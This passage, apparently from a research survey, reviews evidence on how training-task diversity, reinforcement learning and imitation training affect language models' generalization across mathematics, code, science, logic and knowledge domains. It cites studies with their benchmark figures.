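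The threshold grew slowly with the difficulty of the problem, roughly doubling each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. The space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the model did not need to see a fixed fraction of them before it learned the general method. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, whereas in CoinRun the larger network needed fewer levels.

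In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained models to follow text-replacement rules. A rule might be to replace "ab" with "xyz", so that "cabd" becomes "cxyzd". They fixed the training set at a million examples and varied the number of different rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they had, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. Performance on new rules rose abruptly at around 400 training rules.

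The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. Zhang, Wang and Charton trained models only on rules whose text followed a strict pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated groups (abcabc) or mirrored groups (abccba). Training on more rules of one kind closed the sampling gap, since the models could apply new rules with the same pattern, but their accuracy on less regular text was zero. Mixing the two kinds of repetition did not help with this shift gap, but mixing all three patterns closed it, provided there were more than 500 rules.

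A likely reason for such thresholds is that memorizing takes more memory with every added task, while a general method takes the same amount however many tasks there are. The small regression network's lower threshold is consistent with this, since a small network has less room to memorize. But limited memory doesn't fully explain the thresholds. Raventós and colleagues also compared their models with blurred versions of the memorized task list, like those an imperfect memory might produce, and the models did better on new tasks than even the best of these versions.

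The instruction-tuning curves show no comparable jump. Each curve averages over many held-out tasks, and the average would rise smoothly if those tasks require abilities that emerge at different points. Pretrained models also begin with some general methods. The variety of instructions still mattered when Zhang, Wang and Charton tuned a pretrained model, Llama 2, to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word. When trained on few different instructions, the model handled only the sentences that needed no change.

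### Whether the curves apply to reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning environments behaved like instruction-tuning tasks, a few hundred varied ones might provide most of the benefit, and each further doubling would add a modest amount. The main objection is that instruction tuning may teach something easier than the skills reinforcement learning is meant to teach. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly determines the format in which it uses them. On this view, instruction-tuning tasks all teach much the same thing, which is to follow instructions. A model could learn that from a few hundred tasks, but we still wouldn't know how many it needs to learn a skill such as reconciling accounts.

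Two results fit this view. FLAN outperformed its starting model on only three of the seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which pretraining already teaches. When Wei and colleagues trained on inputs and answers without instructions, the average score over four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3.

The Super-NaturalInstructions results also suggest that much of the gain came from learning to respond properly. An untuned 11-billion-parameter model scored 30.2 on the held-out English tasks, barely above the 28.5 that a program got by copying an example answer from the prompt. Tuning on other tasks raised the model's score to 62.0, and tuning directly on the test tasks raised it to 74.3, so training on other tasks produced 72% of the improvement that direct training did. The transfer ratio for the agents of Xi and colleagues was about 0.08. The two figures are calculated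 differently, but a model that can hardly follow instructions at first can easily improve on every task at once by learning to follow them.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information adaptation adds. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the model's weights. A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some tasks. With models that had only been pretrained, reaching the best scores could take programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced the size needed by several orders of magnitude.

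This supports the idea that pretraining provides most of what a model needs. It does not show that a few environments are enough, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, not the work needed to find it. Discovering a small change to a model may still take many tasks and attempts.

Other evidence suggests that the hypothesis fits reasoning less well than style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance after tuning follows a power law in the number of examples, and that reasoning improves significantly as examples are added. They also found that suitable training helps models use new knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what a tuned model has learned and adds only that part to the untuned model.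 This made the untuned model's answers safe and inoffensive, but it still trailed the tuned model in grade-school mathematics. Mathematics was also an early target of reinforcement learning, so the early flattening of the instruction-tuning curves may be a poor guide to reinforcement learning.

The evidence that varied tasks help more than repeated ones is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of tasks. The regression and text-replacement models started from random weights, so they had no existing skills to draw on, and they still needed many different tasks before they could handle new ones. But the threshold was around 400 tasks for one problem and above 16,000 for the other, and both problems are far simpler than office work.

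The figure of 64 examples per task is also unlikely to carry over to reinforcement learning. Each instruction-tuning example shows the model a correct answer, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first produce a successful attempt itself. Unlike instruction-tuning tasks, agent environments also differ from one another in their tools and interfaces. More training tasks can still improve performance on new ones. For reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with automatic checks, *RLVE* (2025) reports that scores in 50 held-out environments rose as the training set grew from 1 environment to 256.

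## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other kinds of reasoning

*RLVE* reports gains in new reasoning environments, but such gains do not establish whether training in one subject helps in a very different one. Most of the controlled evidence on that question concerns mathematics and code.

Three studies from 2025 seem to disagree. One found that gains rarely extend beyond the training domain, another that they carry over well when the model is trained with reinforcement learning, and the third that this depends on the domain tested. Much of the disagreement comes from their different starting models and tests.

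### Eighteen published models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 openly available reasoning models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. For each domain they calculated a weighted gain:

gain = Σ NₜRₜ (trained score − starting score) / Σ NₜRₜ

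Nₜ is the number of problems in benchmark t, and Rₜ is the number of times the researchers ran it. They ran two small mathematics benchmarks 16 times and the others once, so the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, count as 480, about as much as the 500 in MATH-500.

On average, the 18 models gained 2.87 points in the domains their reinforcement learning had covered and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. The median changes were +1.7 and −2.5 points, respectively. Eight models got worse even in their own training domains, and six improved outside them.

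Training on mathematics or code seemed to improve performance on the other. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in code, and those trained only on code gained 9.49 in code and 15.44 in mathematics. But models trained on either or both lost 0.27 points in the knowledge domain. Training on knowledge tasks seemed to transfer strongly to both, adding 21.40 points in mathematics and 12.16 in code.

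These averages depend heavily on a few models with unusual starting points. One 7-billion-parameter model trained on code rose from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 0.5% to 76.8% on a set of basic programming exercises. The model it was trained from could probably already solve many of these problems but did not give its answers in a usable form. The 21.40-point gain also depends largely on one model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, whose AIME score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. Hu and colleagues list its reinforcement learning as instruction following, which alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The two models trained on finance mostly got worse at mathematics.

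### One small model, three training sets

Published models differ in many ways besides their training domain, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm (GRPO) and settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The table gives percentage scores on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
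|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
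| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics improved performance on code, but training on code did little for mathematics, whereas among the published models each had helped the other. Neither improved performance on the knowledge domain as a whole, though training on knowledge problems gave a small but statistically significant gain in mathematics. When Hu and colleagues pooled the two domains outside each copy's training, no copy improved significantly.

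The results give only limited support to the conclusion that training on mathematics does not help with law, finance or medicine. Law scores hardly changed, and scores on the two medical benchmarks moved in opposite directions. Only finance scores fell sharply, and they fell for all three copies of the model, including the one trained on knowledge problems. That copy scored lower on the benchmarks in its own domain even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. "Knowledge" is such a broad category that practising one part of it may not help with another.

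The starting model also limits what the experiment can show. It had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so training on mathematics raised its average mathematics score by only about 3 points. When Hu and colleagues trained a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 outside it, a transfer ratio of about 0.22. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on basic programming exercises fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Much of the medical gain may come from better answer formatting, but the run contradicts any general rule that training on mathematics improves code and does not affect medicine.

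The significance tests account for chance in answering the questions but not for variation between training runs, which may be large. After one pass through the data, the main model scored 87.1% on MATH-500, while the model in a longer run of the same mathematics experiment scored 72.6%. This gap is several times larger than most of the transfer effects.

### Structured and unstructured reasoning

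Hu and colleagues explain their results by proposing that gains carry over when the trained and untrained domains share a pattern of reasoning. Structured reasoning follows deterministic logical steps with precise syntax and meaning, as in a proof or a program. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps and requires interpretation, broad knowledge and judgment about incomplete or conflicting evidence. Reconciling a column of figures is mostly structured, while deciding whether a contract clause covers an unforeseen event is mostly unstructured.

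To test the distinction, the researchers had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark problems and another label each step of its reasoning as restating the question, setting up, planning, executing, considering cases, checking or concluding. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains with the Jeffreys divergence:

divergence = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains, and the divergence is zero when the shares are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks.

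Those distances fit the claim that mathematics and code are closely related. They cannot explain why transfer would run in only one direction, since the distance is the same both ways. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the elements of structured reasoning, so practising unstructured reasoning trains both.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares mathematics problems and ordinary chat prompts as training material for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with answer checks did. But open-ended writing improved most with open-ended prompts and a reward model, and the gains from an answer checker levelled off regardless of the prompts. The mathematics result suggests that part of the usual gain in mathematics does not come from learning mathematical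 methods.

### Mathematics alone, by reinforcement and by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that many of those strong in mathematics had not improved at other tasks or had become worse at them. Training method predicted this difference better than model size did. Models trained by reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost them.

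They measured this with a "transferability index". For each benchmark they took the relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, and averaged it over a group of benchmarks:

index = 100 × average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in mathematics

Differences in points are a safer measure than the index. Because the index divides by the old score, it is very sensitive to benchmarks on which the starting model scored badly. It is also very sensitive when the gain in mathematics is small. One model barely improved in mathematics and got an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, although it improved less on those tasks than a model with an index of 79.6.

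To compare the methods directly, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with correct answers as the reward. Two others were trained to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one with its long "thinking" text and one without. The table gives average scores, and its third row leaves out ACPBench, a test of planning.

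| Group of benchmarks | Starting model | Imitation, with thinking | Imitation, without thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench (3) | 36.6 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 46.2 |
| Non-reasoning (4) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The transfer ratio from mathematics to other reasoning is about 0.80 for reinforcement learning, ten times the ratio for Xi and colleagues' agents. Much of this comes from one benchmark, ACPBench, where the starting model scored only 10.7% and every training method raised that to at least 65%. Other researchers tested the same starting model in 2026 and it scored 54.3%, so most of the jump probably reflects the form of its answers. Without ACPBench, the ratio is 0.36 for reinforcement learning, still far above the 0.04 for imitation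 with thinking. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 15.1 points on graduate-level science questions and 10.9 points on programming problems.

The non-reasoning tests include following instructions, spotting false answers and answering questions about a passage. Imitation training greatly lowered scores on these tests, while reinforcement learning raised them by an average of 7.6 points, with most of that gain coming from one conversational test.

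### Drift from the starting model

Huan and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing how much each training method changed the model. They recorded the model's internal activations on the same questions before and after training, reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, and measured how far their centre had moved. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation with thinking.

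They also compared the models' next-word probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation without thinking. In one example, the user asks for a resignation email. Only 14 tokens in the reinforcement-trained model's answer ranked differently in the starting model's predictions, and several of those were relevant to the task. In the answer from the model that had imitated thinking text, 158 tokens did, including many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", which are not useful in an email.

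The evidence from activations is less convincing than the evidence from outputs. On non-reasoning tasks, the centre of the activations moved almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as after imitation with thinking (38.2), yet the reinforcement learning model gained 7.6 points on those tasks while the imitation model lost 24.5.

A 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the model is trained with rewards or supervised learning. In on-policy training, the model learns from its own attempts. These are text it was already likely to produce, so an update can favour the better attempts without changing much else. Solutions written by another model (off-policy data) may contain many words that the learner would almost never have produced, so learning to reproduce them changes how it writes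 as well as how it does mathematics.

Other work supports the idea that a model's own attempts are good training material, even when the update doesn't use a reward. In *ROSS* (2026), supervised training on a model's own successful attempts at mathematics problems raised its score from 56.8 to 60.8 on a programming benchmark and from 33.3 to 36.8 on an instruction-following benchmark. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models wrote their own answers to code or science questions, and a stronger teacher model supplied the training signal. Their mathematics generally improved even though the training included no mathematics questions. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions, so the teacher accounted for much of what carried over.

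### Longer imitation also carries over

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, dispute the claim that imitation fails to transfer. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B. One pass through the data produced the familiar result of a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they extended training to eight passes, scores on many other tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting model's.

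By the end, the model's score on programming problems had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, on graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. On nearly every benchmark, eight passes through 2,500 solutions worked better than one pass through 20,000, with the number of updates held equal.

Transfer depended on the quality of the data and the model's ability. Training on lower-quality solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Training on long reasoning also had a drawback for the strong model, which became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

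Transfer therefore does not require on-policy training, although on-policy training seems to avoid the early losses. Ren and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning for comparison, so their experiment cannot show which method transfers better when both run to completion. Imitation also needs a stronger model to copy, which a frontier developer does not have.

### Six domains in Guru

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a set of about 92,000 gradable problems in six domains:

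- mathematics
- code
- science
- logic, such as puzzles in which clues fix who lives in which house
- simulation, which means predicting a program's input or output without running it
- questions about tables

The researchers took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained separate copies of two pretrained models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each set. The results were similar for both sizes. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model had trained on that domain. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science well.

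Training on other domains helped with the easier mathematics and programming tests but much less with the harder problems in AIME and LiveCodeBench. In a separate experiment, training the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of an unfiltered set raised its AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Selecting tasks by difficulty in one domain can therefore reduce the benefit in others.

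Transfer in Guru may look better than it was because the researchers kept the checkpoint (saved version) from each run with the best average over all 13 test tasks, including those from other domains. This selects a checkpoint from before any later decline. When models trained on the harder mathematics problems, for example, HumanEval scores collapsed after about 100 training steps.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues also trained models on all of Guru and compared them with others trained from the same pretrained models. In the published version of the paper, their models beat the best of the others by an average of 7.3% at 7 billion parameters and 7.8% at 32 billion. Two of the comparison models, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, were trained mainly on mathematics. Individual scores from an earlier version of the paper show where domain data made a difference at 32 billion parameters.

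| Benchmark | Guru | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 50.6 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.3 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| FinQA (financial tables) | 46.1 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 82.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 45.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher in science than Guru, which had been trained on science. Both mathematics models also came within a point of Guru on financial tables, where many questions are mainly arithmetic. Neither could do the logic puzzles, although such low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar answer formats. Logic puzzles are highly structured, so whether a task is structured does not by itself predict whether mathematics training will help.

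Later studies also found that training on other domains transfers poorly to logic. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but only about 30% after training on other domains. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports mostly positive transfer among mathematics, science and code in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but found that training on instruction following harmed tool use and other agent tasks. Results involving puzzles and code are less consistent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzle training often improved mathematics but had no consistent effect on code. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which mathematics training raised puzzle scores by 13.35% and lowered code scores by 3.23%, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for code.

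### The same training data on two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the central experiment of Huan and colleagues with the same mathematics problems. They trained the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model. The table compares their results with those of the earlier studies, showing the change in points after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The medical exam is MedQA for Hu and colleagues and HEAD-QA for the others.

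| Experiment | MATH-500 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | +2.9 | +2.8 | not tested | −2.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3B | +7.4 | +0.5 | not tested | +33.4 |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen 14B | +27.4 | +10.9 | +15.1 | +2.6 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen 14B | +11.9 | +5.9 | +4.9 | +0.9 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma 12B | +2.0 | +0.3 | −2.2 | −0.5 |

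Apart from the Llama run, the experiments' results are more consistent than their conclusions. Programming improved at least slightly in every run, and it improved most in the runs where mathematics improved most. Science improved only in the Qwen models. Gemma learned little mathematics from the training, so there was little to carry over. Medical knowledge barely changed in most runs, but HEAD-QA may be a poor test of transfer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored it by which option the model assigned the highest probability, which gives a model no chance to use better reasoning.

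The replication did not confirm that reinforcement learning leaves general abilities intact. The Qwen model's score fell by 6.6 points on instruction following and 6.7 on spotting false answers, whereas Huan and colleagues had found gains of 0.8 and 5.0. The model also got worse at making a single correct tool call. In one case it made the right call, then simulated further interaction and repeated the call. Training by imitation still did more damage, lowering Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

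Training on 48,000 mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 14.3% to 33.1%. Training on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming raised it to 46.2%. This is a single run, but it suggests that some variety can help even in mathematics, the domain that already has the most data.

### How far the results reach

These models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters in the three main studies and 12 and 14 billion in the 2026 repeat. Hu and colleagues compared published models of different sizes from the same families and found no clear trend in transfer as size increased. Those models often differed in more than size, so the comparison provides little evidence about frontier systems.

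The training runs were also short. Cheng, Huang and colleagues stopped most of theirs after 200 steps, and Hu and colleagues went through their data once in the main experiment. When Hu and colleagues made a second pass, the difference between held-in and held-out gains grew at first and then levelled off. Short runs might therefore overstate transfer from reinforcement learning, whereas they understated it for imitation.

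Gains on familiar benchmarks can also have causes other than better reasoning. Hu and colleagues removed overlaps between their training and test problems, but outsiders cannot fully check what a model was pretrained on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite findings that even random or incorrect rewards can raise mathematics scores, especially in Qwen models, on which most of this evidence rests. Learning the expected answer format can also raise scores. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements raised its MATH-500 score from 13% to 65%. The first 42 points came from the imitation stage, partly because the model learned to put its answer where the grader checked for it, and reinforcement learning added about 10 more.

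Mixed training data make it hard to tell which domain produced a gain, but they may still be useful to a developer. In Guru, a model trained on an even mixture of six domains usually matched or beat the models trained on one domain, although it saw six times as many problems. Hu and colleagues kept the total at about 40,000 problems, a third from each of their three domains. Their mixed model gained 1.91 points in code but lost 3.62 in mathematics and 2.17 in the knowledge domain.

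## Why a skill learned in one domain carries over or does not

Training on mathematics made the Qwen models better at programming and science but improved their performance very little on medical exams or logic puzzles. A developer who knew why could predict which untrained tasks would improve and build environments only for the others. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which lead to different predictions.

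According to the elicitation account, a model acquires its abilities in pretraining, and reinforcement learning makes it more reliably choose successful approaches that it already used some of the time. Gains should then carry over to any subject that pretraining covered well, and they should appear early in training. The trained model's advantage should also shrink or vanish when the starting model gets many attempts at each task, since it would eventually find the same solutions.

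One explanation is that the model learns habits that suit almost any problem, such as checking results, backtracking from dead ends and breaking a task into parts. If so, the subject of the training tasks should hardly matter, and practice on a number game could help with chemistry.

According to the domain-skills account, the model learns procedures specific to one subject or one program, like the steps for closing a company's books each month. If so, it should learn to do things the starting model never managed, but only in the trained domain and in tasks that share its procedures.

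More than one explanation can be true of the same training run. The elicitation and habit explanations also overlap, because a model may already backtrack sometimes before reinforcement learning.

### What many attempts reveal about the starting model

The best-known evidence for the elicitation account comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

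pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. With 64 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, so the problem seems well within its ability. But if training samples attempts in groups of eight, about 85% of the groups (0.98^8) contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 0.1%, over 99% of groups contain no success, though the model still has a 64% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. A starting model can therefore have an ability that is nearly impossible to reinforce directly. Practice on other tasks could help by raising the success rate. An increase from 2% to 10% would reduce the share of groups without a success from 85% to 43%.

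Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

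The curves cross if, for example, the starting model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model over a longer training run, using 2,000 competition mathematics problems for training and 821 others from the same collection for testing. The table gives percentages.

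| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, the model improved almost as much on new problems (14.9 points) as on its training problems (16.2). In the next 300 steps, it gained another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones. Most of the improvement on new problems came early, as the elicitation account predicts.

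Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest grade-school problems they had solved. The starting model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where the answer has to pass a set of tests, and the two models' pass@k curves crossed there too. In a weaker check, on only two problems, Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were ones the starting model was likely to write.

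Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to reinforcement learning's reliance on the model's own attempts, because an attempt that departs far from its usual output is likely to be nonsense and fail. The size of the network is not the cause, since a model of the same size that had learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions outperformed its starting model at every k. The researchers suggest that better exploration, or many rounds of interaction with an environment, might overcome the limit. None of their tests involved such interaction, so the results may not hold for agents.

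Drawing out abilities a model already has can still improve its performance a lot. After training with any of six algorithms, the model's score on new problems with one attempt at each remained more than 40 points below the starting model's score with 256 attempts at each.

Later work supports the elicitation account for short runs on familiar problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved every one within 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question. Reasoning training that began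 from a pretrained model brought large gains in mathematics and logic, and usually caused little forgetting except of facts about culture and general knowledge. They caution that such gains often reflect better use of existing knowledge. Their comparison does not separate reinforcement learning from imitation.

### New abilities on unfamiliar problems

Critics of Yue and colleagues replied that mathematics and code are the wrong place to look for new abilities, because pretraining covers both so well that the starting model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. *ProRL* (2025), the best-known reply, argues that reinforcement learning can find new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar and training lasts long enough. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's gains with many attempts per problem (large k) came on tasks where the starting model did poorly, notably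 two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a more extreme case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, until the researchers trained it in stages and raised its success rate to 100%. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a similar result in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

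These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce abilities that sampling from the starting model would not reveal. They are weaker evidence of transfer, because the test problems came from the same family as the training problems. The domain-skills account predicts a new ability that stays within one family of puzzles.

### What pretraining has to supply

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems so that they could control what pretraining covered. They could set the number of arithmetic operations in a problem and its context, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

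Their first experiment varied difficulty. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and no amount of reinforcement learning improved pass@128 on those. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points and helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations. When the researchers trained on problems of 17 to 20 operations instead, the model almost never succeeded and the reward stayed flat. Yue and colleagues and their critics may therefore both be right about the tasks they studied. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls much the same view the current consensus.

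The second experiment varied context. Zhang, Neubig and Yue first trained the models on zoo problems of every length but few or no school problems, and in most cases only the simplest school problems, with two operations. They then changed the number of school problems in reinforcement learning.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
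|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% (simplest only) | 50% | Little or no improvement |
| 1% (simplest only) | 50% | Success on problems of up to 20 operations |
| 1% (simplest only) | None, or 1% | Little improvement |
| 1% (simplest only) | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1% (all lengths) | None | Substantial improvement |

The first two rows contain the study's main finding, that reinforcement learning fails in a context almost absent from pretraining but works once exposure reaches about 1%. However, half of the reinforcement learning tasks in those runs were school problems, so the result shows when a model can learn from training in a context, not whether it can do without that training. The other rows address transfer more directly. When pretraining included only the simplest school problems, reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone brought little gain on school problems,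 but making a tenth of the training tasks school problems was enough. When pretraining included a few school problems of every length, the model needed no reinforcement learning on them.

If real domains behave this way, developers might need to cover many kinds of work but with only a few tasks in each. The result may not extend that far, because school and zoo problems differ in vocabulary but use the same arithmetic, whereas bookkeeping and contract review have different procedures. The 1% figure is also rough, because the researchers tested only 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. They kept the size of the pretraining set fixed, so it is unclear whether the share or the number of school problems matters. One percent of this small set is about 100 million tokens.

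Developers can also use mid-training to add what pretraining lacks. In this stage, which comes before reinforcement learning, the model learns from selected text, often worked solutions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used problems of 11 to 14 operations for mid-training and kept total compute constant. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems of 15 to 20 operations. Using a fifth of the compute for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt scores on problems like those used in mid-training, while using four fifths worked better on harder problems. With more total compute, reinforcement learning alone solved the largest share of the hardest problems within 128 attempts each (pass@128).

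Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that mid-training also explains why Qwen models respond so well to reinforcement learning. They cite work in which Llama models came close to Qwen's results after mid-training on structured reasoning. Some of the transfer that researchers attribute to reinforcement learning in Qwen may thus depend on earlier training.

### Combining skills

Real work usually requires several skills at once, so a model might know every step of a task and still fail at the whole. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three kinds of generalization in mathematics:

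- Exploratory generalization applies a known method to a harder problem. A model that has practised counting rectangles in an octagon must count them in a twelve-sided figure.
- Compositional generalization combines methods that the model practised separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and factorizing polynomials, it must find the common factor of two polynomials.
- Transformative generalization needs a different approach. A model that has learned to count words case by case must instead count all possible words and subtract the invalid ones.

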